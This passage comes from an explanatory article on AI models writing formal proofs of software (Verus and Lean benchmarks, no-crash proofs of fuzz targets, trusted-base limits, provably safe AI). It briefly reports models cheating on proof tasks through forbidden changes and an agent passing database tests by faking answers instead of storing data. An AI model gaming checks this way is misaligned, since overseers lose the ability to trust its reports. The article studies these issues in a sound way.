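  var best: int

  predicate Valid()
    reads this
  {
    |items| > 0 && best in items && forall k :: k in items ==> k <= best
  }

  method Add(x: int)
    requires Valid()
    modifies this
    ensures Valid() && items == old(items) + [x]
  {
    items := items + [x];
    if x > best { best := x; }
  }
}
```

`Valid()` contains the same two conditions as the specification of `Largest`, but they now describe stored data. Every method may assume `Valid()` is true when it starts and must ensure it is true when it ends. A `Remove` method that deletes the best score without updating `best` would break this rule, and `Add` would then start from a false assumption.

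Changing one part of the code can also break proofs elsewhere. If someone changes `Valid()` to allow an empty list, `Add` stops verifying even though its own code is the same. Adding −5 to an empty list whose `best` is 0 would leave `best` at 0. In a large project, one such change can affect hundreds of proofs.

### From small programs to whole modules

The usual starting point for Verus is VerusBench, a set of 150 small programs released with a proof-writing system called AutoVerus. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), 78 of them come from a set of basic Python exercises and 11 from Clover, both by way of Dafny. Another 38 are array programs originally from a verification contest for C and Java, and the remaining 23 are mostly tutorial examples. The average task has 52 lines, of which 11 are proof, mostly loop invariants. *VeruSAGE-Bench*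 (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even older models score above 70% with a suitable agent or extra training.

RepoVBench takes its 383 tasks from VeriSMo, a security module for virtual machines on AMD processors. *RAG-Verus* (2025) reports that the benchmark excludes every function that verifies without a proof, so a model cannot score by returning files unchanged, as it can on DafnyBench. The median proof has only eight lines, but 331 of the 383 proofs depend on other functions in the project, so the difficulty lies in finding the right ones. The RAG-Verus system searches the project for related code and similar proofs and adds them to the prompt. Yang and colleagues report that this approach, with GPT-4o, solved fewer than 20% of the tasks from real systems.

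*VeriStruct* (2025) tests complete data structures. It has 11 Rust modules with 129 functions, and the model writes the specifications and the rule that corresponds to `Valid()` as well as the proofs. The system verified 128 functions but only 10 modules, because one unproved function leaves its whole module unfinished. The model-written specifications could be too weak, so these results aren't directly comparable to scores on fixed specifications.

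### The 849 tasks of VeruSAGE-Bench

VeruSAGE-Bench is much larger. Its tasks come from eight verified Rust projects, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Each task is a single function or lemma. Yang and colleagues delete its proof and put the function or lemma in one file with every definition it depends on. If the original proof used other lemmas, the file keeps their statements without their proofs, and Verus assumes those statements are true. The model must write the missing proof without changing the code or the specifications.

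The average sizes, in lines per task, show how different these tasks are from earlier ones:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Specification | Proof | Loop invariants within the proof | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBench | 150 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 52 |
| AlphaVerus (translated from DafnyBench) | 247 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 38 |
| HumanEval-Verus | 74 | 25 | 29 | 7 | 166 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench | 849 | 498 | 54 | 1 | 954 |

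Loop invariants make up most of the work in DafnyBench and VerusBench but are rare here, because system code has few loops. The proofs rely on induction, contradiction, reasoning about individual bits and, above all, helper lemmas. The amount of text to read has grown even more than the amount of proof to write. Tasks from the Kubernetes controller average 2,037 lines of specification, because the specification describes the whole system and how its state can change.

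Yang and colleagues ran each model once per task in a general coding agent, which could run Verus any number of times and look things up in Verus's standard library. They also built their own Verus agent, in which a planner chooses among specialized routines, such as ones for case analysis or arithmetic. This second agent was limited to 20 steps or 20 minutes.

| Model | Solved with the general agent | Solved with the Verus agent | Average cost per task, general agent |
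|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% | $0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% | about $0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% | $6.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% | $5.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | Not run | $13.65 |

The Verus agent helped the weaker models, which made many syntax errors, but held back the stronger ones. On one function from the memory allocator, Sonnet 4.5 used it to reach a correct proof in ten small steps, but by then the 20-minute limit had passed. With the general agent, the same model rewrote most of the file and finished in two and a half minutes.

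Skill on small programs does not carry over well to real projects. AutoVerus with o4-mini solved only 20% of VeruSAGE-Bench. But Opus 4.5 solved 94%, a high score for code of this kind, and memorization does not seem to explain it. One of the projects, the operating system Atmosphere, was unpublished when the tests began in late November 2025, and Opus 4.5 solved 93% of its tasks. Sonnet 4.5's proofs also differed a lot from the human ones, with a median overlap of 6.5% of the added lines. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, so current models would probably do better.

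Even strong models needed Verus's feedback. Sonnet 4.5 ran Verus just once in only 21 of its successes, about 3%. It often guessed which facts the solver needed and used Verus to check the guesses, which made its proofs long. The median successful proof added 24 lines, compared with nine for people.

The agents also had a tool that checked their answers for forbidden changes. Without it, Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks and Sonnet 4.5 on 7%. No model cheated on more than 1.5% of tasks when it had the tool, and the remaining cheating happened mostly when the model could not find a real proof.

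### Where the proofs failed

The Kubernetes controller was the hardest project for every model. Its proofs often need an inductive invariant, a property that each step of the system preserves. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step never equals 3, but a direct proof of this by induction fails. Assuming only that the counter is not 3 allows it to be 1, and the next step would then make it 3. The proof works with the stronger claim that the counter is always even, which each step preserves and which rules out 3.

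Yang and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 could not come up with invariants for the controller that were stronger than the property it had to prove. The same problem accounts for the 17% of controller tasks that Opus 4.5 failed.

Sonnet 4.5 had trouble with hidden definitions in an operating system component that manages memory. Large projects often hide the body of a definition so that its author can change it later, and other files have to rely on lemmas about it. If `Valid()` were hidden, for example, a proof in another file could use a lemma that `Valid()` implies `best in items`, but not the body of `Valid()`. Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat the hidden body as necessary even though the lemmas were enough.

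In the storage project, a macro (code that generates other code) creates functions that give the size and alignment of data in memory. Sonnet 4.5 had the macro's source but did not work out what it would produce. None of these three difficulties comes up in a one-function problem like `Largest`.

Lemma statements reveal part of the answer, because they show how a person divided up the proof. The original proofs for 460 of the tasks used lemmas, and Yang and colleagues made a harder version of each of those tasks by removing them. Without the lemmas, Opus 4.5's score on these tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 71% to 57%. On the controller, Opus 4.5 solved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at an average of $96 per task. It gave up on one of them after spending more than $500.

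The 37 tasks that no model solved and the 58 controller tasks without lemmas now form a separate hard set. The best score on it is 25%, and all of these successes are on the controller tasks, since no model solved the other 37.

Putting each task in a single file also means the model doesn't have to search through the project. In a small trial, Sonnet 4.5 worked in the original projects instead. It proved three functions from a key-value store, at 2.2 times the cost. It also retried two Atmosphere functions that it had proved from single files. It proved one again, but used up its token allowance on the other after an hour and more than $40. Working in the full project can also help, because the model can imitate the surrounding proofs.

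People also did much of the work before any model was tested on these tasks. They chose what the system should guarantee, split that into a specification for each function, and fixed the code until it could be proved. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models can do this for a whole project.

### Proofs that people had left unfinished

Every VeruSAGE-Bench task comes from a finished proof, so a solution always exists, which isn't guaranteed in real work. Atmosphere's developers were still working on it, so Yang and colleagues could also try Sonnet 4.5 on proofs that nobody had finished. One file had ten unproved lemmas, and the model completed it in 12 minutes for $11. It then finished 23 of 25 other functions, at an average of $8.45 each.

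Five of the lemmas in that file had wrong statements. One stated that the first element of a list never appears again in the rest of the list, which is false for `[1, 1]`. After several failed attempts, the model found this counterexample and added the condition that the list has no duplicates. The human experts agreed with all five corrections. A benchmark that forbids changes to the specification would have recorded failures on these lemmas, although noticing the mistakes was the most useful thing the model could do.

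Of 17 functions with a nearly complete human proof, Sonnet 4.5 verified 16 when it could see that proof, but only six when it started from scratch.

### Lean proofs inside a cryptography library

The Beneficial AI Foundation's Dalek Bench (*dalek-lean-bench*) requires Lean proofs as part of an effort to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve cryptography. Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean files containing the library's types and functions, and the proofs go in separate files beside them.

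Cryptographic code makes it easy to see how proofs depend on each other. On 64-bit machines, curve25519-dalek stores a number of about 255 bits as five smaller ones, called limbs:

```text
value = a0 + 2^51 * a1 + 2^102 * a2 + 2^153 * a3 + 2^204 * a4
```

The addition function adds the limbs in pairs and skips carrying to save time. Limbs below 2^51 can therefore grow to just under 2^52 after one addition. The library allows this as long as they stay below 2^54, because larger limbs could make a later multiplication overflow. For the rest of the library to rely on addition, its proof must show that the result is correct and that the limbs stay within a bound matching the one the multiplication proof assumes. A model given only the addition function cannot know which bound to prove.

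Progress in a project like this is harder to measure than performance on separate tasks. Beneficial AI Foundation automatically checks that the Lean project builds, but it allows the placeholder `sorry` because it often marks work in progress, so a successful build does not mean that the library is verified. The developers sometimes change the Rust code so that Aeneas can translate it, as was done for Rust-Prover, and they record the differences.

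### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

People wrote or adapted the code in all these projects with verification in mind. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs about ordinary software, produced with Theorem, a formal verification company. Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs are for the proof assistant Rocq, and Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that they came to 180 million lines.

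The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It needs an entry point, a short piece of code that takes some bytes and passes them to the library. For a C version of the largest-element example, it might look like this:

```c
int test_largest(const int8_t *data, size_t size) {
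  if (size == 0) return 0;
  largest(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer can run a test millions of times and still miss the one input that makes it fail. Anthropic regularly has its models look for crashes in about a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects, which have roughly 7,000 entry points. With one attempt per entry point, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused basic crashes in 150 to 175 cases. The other entry points may be safe, or the models may have missed crashes there.

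A proof can settle the matter. The entry point already defines which code to run and where its input comes from, so it needs only a "for every" in front of it to become a specification:

```text
for every input d smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test, run on d, exits normally
```

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that this conversion was automatic. Nobody had to write a specification for each library, which would have taken experts a lot of time. Claude then had to prove the resulting theorem.

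"Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). If the loop in `largest` ran one step too far and read past the end of the array, the theorem would be false. It holds under these conditions:

- It covers 239 entry points. Library code that these tests never reach is not part of the proof.
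- The input is smaller than 64 MB.
- The program is compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design.
- The program runs in a single thread and does not load other libraries while it runs.
- The processor and the Linux system around the program are mathematical models. Faulty hardware is outside them.

### What "does not crash" leaves out

A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The theorem about `test_largest` would be true even if `largest` returned 0 for every array, much like the version of `Largest` without postconditions that Dafny accepted. Proving that existing C code has no memory errors is still valuable by itself, since those errors are a major source of security holes.

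The theorem gets stronger if the test checks the result. If `test_largest` stored the result in `m` and ended with `assert(m >= data[0])`, the proof would rule out a function that always returns 0, because a failed assertion counts as a crash. A function that always returns `data[0]` would still pass. How much each of the 239 theorems establishes therefore depends on what the original test checks.

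OpenNET also describes two results that go beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a common compression format, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python in Rust and proved in Verus that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. To check that description, the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The several hundred differences were known edge cases, but a proof alone would not have revealed them, because the interpreter matched its specification there too.

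Existing software often lacks a precise specification. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) note that Python has no exact written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 translate CPython's C functions into Lean line by line, and tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before anyone tried to prove anything about it. A separate agent then decided whether to accept the translation.

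By 9 November this had produced 4,071 accepted functions, about 16% of CPython, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but only testing and review connect the copies to the original C code. The Anthropic project's proofs are about the compiled program itself, so they don't have this gap.

### The size of the proofs

Proofs about compiled code are long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of Rocq for one program of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The total is close to that of all Andrews and Zhang's Lean files together, which have 613,318 lines. The seL4 team wrote 23 lines of proof for each line of C, and one line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so they needed far fewer lines per instruction. Compiled code has no variables or arrays, so a proof has to track where each value is in memory and registers, which probably explains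 much of the difference.

Nobody could have written proofs this long by hand for 123 libraries. Rocq's kernel checks the proofs, so people don't need to read them. A person still has to read the theorem and the models of the processor and Linux, but all three are the same for every library.

Verifying compiled code also removes the need to trust the compiler. But a proof about a RISC-V program does not automatically apply to the same library on an ordinary PC, where the compiler produces different instructions.

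Later that month, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a machine-checked proof for x86, the processor family that most PCs use. The proof covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete program, including the standard C library built into it. The security companies behind the project combined AI models with expert guidance. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. This is one program rather than 123 libraries, but the limitation to RISC-V looks temporary.

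### Bugs found by failed proofs

If a program can crash, the no-crash theorem is false and can't be proved. Attempts to prove it tend to fail at the faulty line, as Dafny did on the version of `Largest` that started from 0. According to OpenNET, Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Some were logic errors rather than memory errors.

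The proofs for such programs therefore apply to the corrected code. Users benefit only once the maintainers accept and release the fix, and any later change to the library requires a new proof. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about cost in VeruSAGE-Bench, arguing that most developers would be unwilling to spend tens or hundreds of dollars on one function every time someone edits it.

Andrews and Zhang had a similar experience with CPython, where their proofs led to 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. CPython is among the most widely used programs in the world and has extensive tests, so these reports are good evidence that proof attempts find errors that testing misses.

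### What a benchmark at this scale would need

The October proofs go beyond the benchmark scores. The libraries were not written to be easy to verify and, unlike VeriContest's problems, were not selected because a proof already existed. There were no reference proofs to learn from. The proofs are also thousands of times longer than the average VeruSAGE-Bench task, which is 54 lines.

But 239 is a count of finished proofs, not a success rate. It is about 3% of the roughly 7,000 entry points in Anthropic's own bug-finding tests. If the easier programs were finished first, the rest could be much harder. A benchmark would need to set its list of entry points in advance and report every failure.

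A benchmark that asks for no-crash proofs could not require one for every program, since some programs will have bugs. This is easier to handle than in other benchmarks, because an input that crashes the program is enough to refute a false no-crash theorem. A grader could accept either a proof, checked by Rocq, or a crashing input, checked by running the program on it. Builders could also plant bugs in some programs. If a system "proved" one of those safe, that would reveal a fault in the machine model, the theorem or the checker.

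Cost would limit how often anyone could run such a benchmark. One run of Opus 4.5 on VeruSAGE-Bench costs about $11,600, at an average of $13.65 per task, and its proofs are far smaller than the ones this benchmark would require. Results would also depend on the models of the processor and of Linux, so every system tested would have to use the same ones. Once the proofs are public, the builders would need new programs or new versions of the old ones to avoid contamination.

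Testing whether programs do what they should would be harder still. Automatic conversion was possible because the no-crash theorem is the same for every library, but correct behaviour differs from one library to the next. A compression library has a published standard to compare with, but most software has only documentation and the expectations of its users. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified. A benchmark of whole projects would have to specify which property to prove for each project, and someone would have to write that property down and check it, which was already difficult for the single functions in CLEVER and VeriContest.

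## What success would mean for AI-written software

If models can prove code correct with few resources, people may not have to read AI-written code before they run it. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications, and every compiler's last step is verification. Max Tegmark, one of their co-authors, had already made a bolder version of the argument with Steve Omohundro in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They argued that a machine can check a proof with little compute, whatever the intentions of the system that wrote it, and that even a very capable, hostile AI cannot prove a false theorem.

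Leonardo de Moura makes the same case to engineers. In Lorica's interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), he explains that anyone relying on a Lean proof has to trust only the kernel. The procedure would be:

1. A person writes or approves a specification.
2. An AI that nobody needs to trust writes the code and a proof.
3. A small, independent program checks the proof.
4. People run the code without reading it.

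An attacker could even have tampered with the AI. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* points out that an attacker who poisons a model's training data can study a test suite and plant bugs that the tests miss. A specification defines correct behaviour independently of the model, so a planted bug that violates the specification would block the proof.

Some companies have already stopped reading the code their AI agents write. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security software company that announced in February 2026 that agents write, test and ship its code. People design the specifications and test scenarios but don't review the code. A proof would be a stronger check than those tests, provided people can write down the properties they care about, the specification is right and easier to review than the code,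 and the trusted base is sound.

### Is the specification easier to check than the code?

A good case for the argument is lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib. Kim Morrison, of the organization that develops Lean, had Claude convert the library to Lean with little human guidance. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 agent sessions. With shorter names, the main theorem is:

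```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original, at every compression level. A reader can understand this without knowing how compression works. According to de Moura, the size limit is there only because the AI needed some bound to finish the proof, and a human engineer would probably have removed it.

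The theorem also doesn't establish by itself that the data gets smaller or that other programs can read the result. A `compress` that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it, as long as `decompress` did the same. Lean-zip also passed zlib's existing tests, which de Moura gives as evidence that the two behave alike.

Other specifications take more expertise to review. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The decoder moves through a table of states. Each state gives a symbol, a number of bits to read and a starting number to which those bits are added, and the sum is the next state. The theorem about this table has four parts:

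- The table has the right size.
- Each symbol has the right number of states for its probability.
- Every possible next state is in the table.
- For each symbol in use and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In the post's 16-state example, symbol B has five states, which lead to states 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. These ranges cover all 16 states without overlap. Several models could prove the theorem in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they had to rewrite some of the code first. A reviewer would need to understand the format to see that these are the right four properties, and a reviewer who understands it could probably review the table-building code as well.

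As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For the largest-element example, that program could sort the array and return the last element. The AI would write the fast loop and prove that the two programs always return the same result. This works well when a simple version exists.

*Why Lean?* (2026) cites an estimate that between 95% and 99% of the proofs in a Lean project need no human review, if one trusts Lean and its mathematical library. That would save a great deal of reading, but people would still have to review the definitions and theorem statements, where the audits of CLEVER and the vericoding benchmark found many mistakes.

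### Sixteen bug fixes and what they prove

Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, tried formal methods on a real product in 2026. He had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building applications with Claude. Claude used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for modelling systems with many interacting parts. Given a couple of short prompts, Claude proposed 16 fixes for bugs and race conditions, which are errors caused by operations happening in an unexpected order.

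Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs are real but deny that such a run can show that the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, a formal verification company, so they stand to gain if experts are still needed. They argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and building an accurate model of the program.

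One example is a queue that several threads share. A valid proof of the wrong property is no help, so someone has to decide whether the proof should show that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that no thread can hold up the others indefinitely. The proof also needs assumptions, such as whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations happen in one indivisible step.

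The formal model can also differ from the program. If Claude reads TypeScript code and writes a Lean version, it may leave out some error handling, and the proof then covers only the Lean version. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark on modelling real systems. When Claude was asked to model how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, it more or less reproduced the model in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd. Formal models written by leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

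A developer can check a suspected bug in the real program, so a bug report based on an inaccurate model is at worst a false alarm that wastes a little time. A proof that there are no bugs can't be checked this way, so a wrong model can hide a real error. Cherny's 16 fixes are therefore good evidence that formalizing code finds bugs, even where the formalization proves little about the code. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model remains useful afterwards as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests.

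Developers have established ways to connect a model to its program. The slide deck *Lean*, on de Moura's website, describes how the developers of Cedar, an authorization system from Amazon Web Services, compare their Lean model with the Rust code on about 100 million random inputs every night. Running both versions takes 12 microseconds per input, or about 20 minutes of computing in total. Microsoft's cryptography library SymCrypt instead uses the translator Aeneas, so the proofs are about a mechanical translation of the engineers' Rust code. Lean FRO (2026) presents Signal Shot as a joint project with Tegmark's foundation and the messaging service Signal. The partners plan to use Aeneas to verify Signal's protocol and Rust code.

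Another solution is to prove that the implementation itself meets its specification, without a separate model, as Crichton (2026) does in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*. He wrote the specifications largely by hand and used AI heavily for the proofs, the division of labour proposed in the hopeful argument.

### When one model writes everything

If the same model writes the formal model, the specification and the proof, the checker can confirm only that the theorem follows from the model's own definitions. Tolmach and Klaus repeat an example from research on translating mathematics into Lean. The task was to translate a deliberately wrong step: if `3^x = 5`, then `3^(x+2) = 51`. The right answer is 45, since `3^(x+2)` is nine times `3^x`. The AI translator wrote:

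```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes `x` a natural number, and no natural number satisfies `3^x = 5`. Because the assumption can never hold, Lean would accept a proof of the false claim. In another cited study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a third study, models used as judges missed a quarter of the faults in Verus specifications that other models had written.

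Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the problem is fundamental. They show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. They also report that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not follow the written proof it accompanies.

That mismatch matters less for software, because the Lean proof doesn't need to resemble an argument in English as long as the theorem is the right one. The general result does apply to translating requirements into specifications, but it concerns all possible texts, and a programmer can ask what an ambiguous request means.

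The bigger problem is that the argument for accepting code from an untrusted author fails if that author also writes the specification. De Moura's attacker cannot get a planted bug past a specification that someone else wrote. But if the compromised model writes the specification, it can leave out the requirement that the bug violates, and the proof will still pass the checker.

A reviewer can still run the specification on known right and wrong outputs, and can check that at least one input satisfies its assumptions. That second check would have exposed the flaw in the theorem above. Running the formal model and the real program on the same inputs can reveal differences between them. Most of these tests need an outside source of truth, such as a published standard, an older program or a person who knows what the software is for. De Moura also wants the proof checker to come from someone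 other than the AI's developer, because a company that supplies both has a conflict of interest.

Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, shows how this can work. Language models wrote its code, proofs and specifications, and experienced maintainers of other cryptography libraries reviewed the specifications by hand. Cryptographic algorithms have detailed public standards that the reviewers could compare the specifications with.

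### What the proof takes for granted

Even with a correct specification and a valid proof, verified software still depends on the rest of its trusted base. Kiran Gopinathan tested this on lean-zip in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so Claude would not know the code was verified, then told it to look for vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, totaling nearly 106 million runs.

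It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code but found a serious one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. To store `n` bytes, the runtime reserves `24 + n` bytes. If `n` is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may write far more than that. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file triggered the error.

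Claude also found that lean-zip's archive reader, which has no theorems, accepts whatever size a ZIP file lists for its contents without checking it. A tiny file that lists a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) makes the program run out of memory and crash.

The post compares this with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Earlier researchers had found no bugs in its verified optimizations but some in its unverified front end. Proofs seem to work well where people apply them, so the remaining risk is in the parts below:

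| Part of the trusted base | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Compiler and runtime | The running program behaves like the source code |
| Libraries in other languages | They do what their Lean or Dafny descriptions state |
| Hardware | The processor carries out each instruction correctly |
| Environment | Files, memory and other programs behave as the model describes |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs, which the Lean kernel bug briefly contradicted |

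A fault in Lean's runtime can affect many programs at once, but fixing it benefits every Lean program that uses the new version. Proofs can also cover lower-level code. Verified Garbage consists of assembly code, the readable form of processor instructions, so its proofs do not depend on a compiler, though they do depend on hand-reviewed models of six kinds of processor.

A proof also leaves out anything the specification doesn't mention, such as how long the program takes. This method compares a secret code with a guess:

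```dafny
method Same(secret: seq<int>, guess: seq<int>) returns (r: bool)
  requires |secret| == |guess|
  ensures r == (secret == guess)
{
  var i := 0;
  while i < |secret|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |secret|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> secret[k] == guess[k]
  {
    if secret[i] != guess[i] { return false; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
  return true;
}
```

The specification fully defines the result but not the timing. The method stops at the first wrong digit, so a guess takes longer to check when more of its leading digits are right. This leak, called a side channel, lets an attacker who can measure the difference find a four-digit code one digit at a time, in at most 40 guesses instead of 10,000.

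De Moura uses a similar example and argues that a proof can rule out these leaks if the specification requires constant time, meaning that no branch or memory access depends on a secret. Verified Garbage proves this property for its assembly code. But the proof would miss a leak from a processor that took longer to multiply some numbers than others, unless the processor model included that timing difference.

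Speed and memory use need their own requirements too. The Zstandard decoder described by ImperialViolet is ten times slower than the standard program, and its proofs hold regardless of speed.

### Letting agents optimize proved code

De Moura also argues that proofs can make AI coding faster, because agents can try risky optimizations and keep only those that preserve the guarantee. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how this worked on lean-zip. Agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, without anyone having to review every version in detail. Lean checked the proof after each change, and benchmarks then measured whether the new version was an improvement.

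In one published benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of data in 4.57 seconds, about 21% less time than the 5.77 seconds a Rust implementation took. But it used more memory, and other highly optimized libraries were still faster.

An agent that only has to pass tests may find a shortcut. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica, in which an agent made a simple database about six times faster by no longer storing data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program calculated the expected answers instead. A theorem that reading a key returns the last value written to it, for every possible value, would have ruled this out. But someone would have had to write that theorem, and it wouldn't guarantee that the data survives a power cut.

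Later projects support de Moura's claim more strongly:

- In *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (2026), de Moura reports that ten agents built a small verified programming language in one weekend. It had five optimizations with correctness proofs, and he wrote none of the code.
- Verified Garbage's developers let models optimize the assembly code freely and rely on the proofs to reject mistakes. They report exceptional performance compared with OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library.
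- Gopinathan (2026), in *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, had agents write a program for FizzBuzz, a counting game that programmers use as an exercise. They produced 1,053 lines of assembly, with one Lean theorem covering every byte it prints on up to 64 threads. Its slowest run, at 334 GB per second, beat the fastest recorded human program on the same machine.

In July, ImperialViolet reported failing at something similar. Proofs that assembly code matched its Lean counterpart worked for tiny functions, but neither the author nor several models could make them work for larger ones. By the end of November, others had done it for a whole cryptography library.

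These results show that agents can optimize code heavily while still proving it correct. Whether requiring a proof makes development faster is still unknown, since nobody ran the same agents on the same program without that requirement. FizzBuzz and cryptography also suit the method unusually well, because their correct output is exactly defined and their speed is easy to measure.

### Properties that are hard to write down

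For some programs, the specification is short and complete. A routine that sorts a sequence `s` into `r` needs only two postconditions:

```dafny
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The result of a sort must be in order and contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Parsers, which turn text or bytes into structured data, are harder to specify, but many read a format with a published standard.

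Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site written entirely in Lean, mostly by Claude Code. Its comment pages show a delete icon only to the person who wrote the comment, and one could state that as a theorem. It is much less clear how to state that visitors can find the icon or understand what it does. The project's official test suites define most of what the site must do, and only a few properties have proofs. The post concludes that code without a theorem is only as reliable as its tests, and that Lean can't check the C libraries the site relies on.

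*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Daniel's Blog, 2026) explains the difference by noting that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on the outside world, so a better programming language can't settle the question. People may also disagree about what the software in a voting system or a medical device should do. De Moura acknowledges this and argues that a public specification at least makes the choice visible, whereas ordinary code would hide it.

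The behaviour of an AI model is even harder to specify. A rule such as "never harm a person" would need formal definitions of harm and of causing it, and a way to predict an action's consequences.

### Proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro want to apply the argument to AI itself. They propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. A DNA synthesizer, for example, would not operate without a proof that the request was safe. They consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect most of the deployed code to be ordinary programs. AI would discover useful algorithms and then rewrite them as such programs, with proofs.

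They divide the work into four steps, which the benchmarks cover unevenly:

| Step | Who does it | Evidence from the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Discover the algorithm or knowledge | AI | Very little, since most problems have known solutions |
| Write the specification | People, with AI help | CLEVER, VERINA and VeriContest, for small programs |
| Write the code | AI | Vericoding and end-to-end tasks |
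| Prove that the code meets the specification | AI | Nearly every benchmark |

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called the last two steps the really hard ones. Models have since improved most on those steps, so this part of their forecast looks good. They may have underestimated how hard it is to write the specification. They consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a proof of this would have to model every way in, including faults in the runtime and the chip, and it would not stop someone who tricks a user into revealing a password.

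*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification within that model. The verifier's guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

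Their main reason is that testing cannot rule out failures. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. They compare AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to define formally, though they point to theoretical proposals. They also warn that safety tests of self-driving cars may stop being valid if other drivers become more aggressive around the cars. The same change could invalidate a world model based on the old behaviour. They therefore want the model to cover all relevant future effects and to err on the side of caution, but a model that allows for every possible reaction might rule out any movement by the car.

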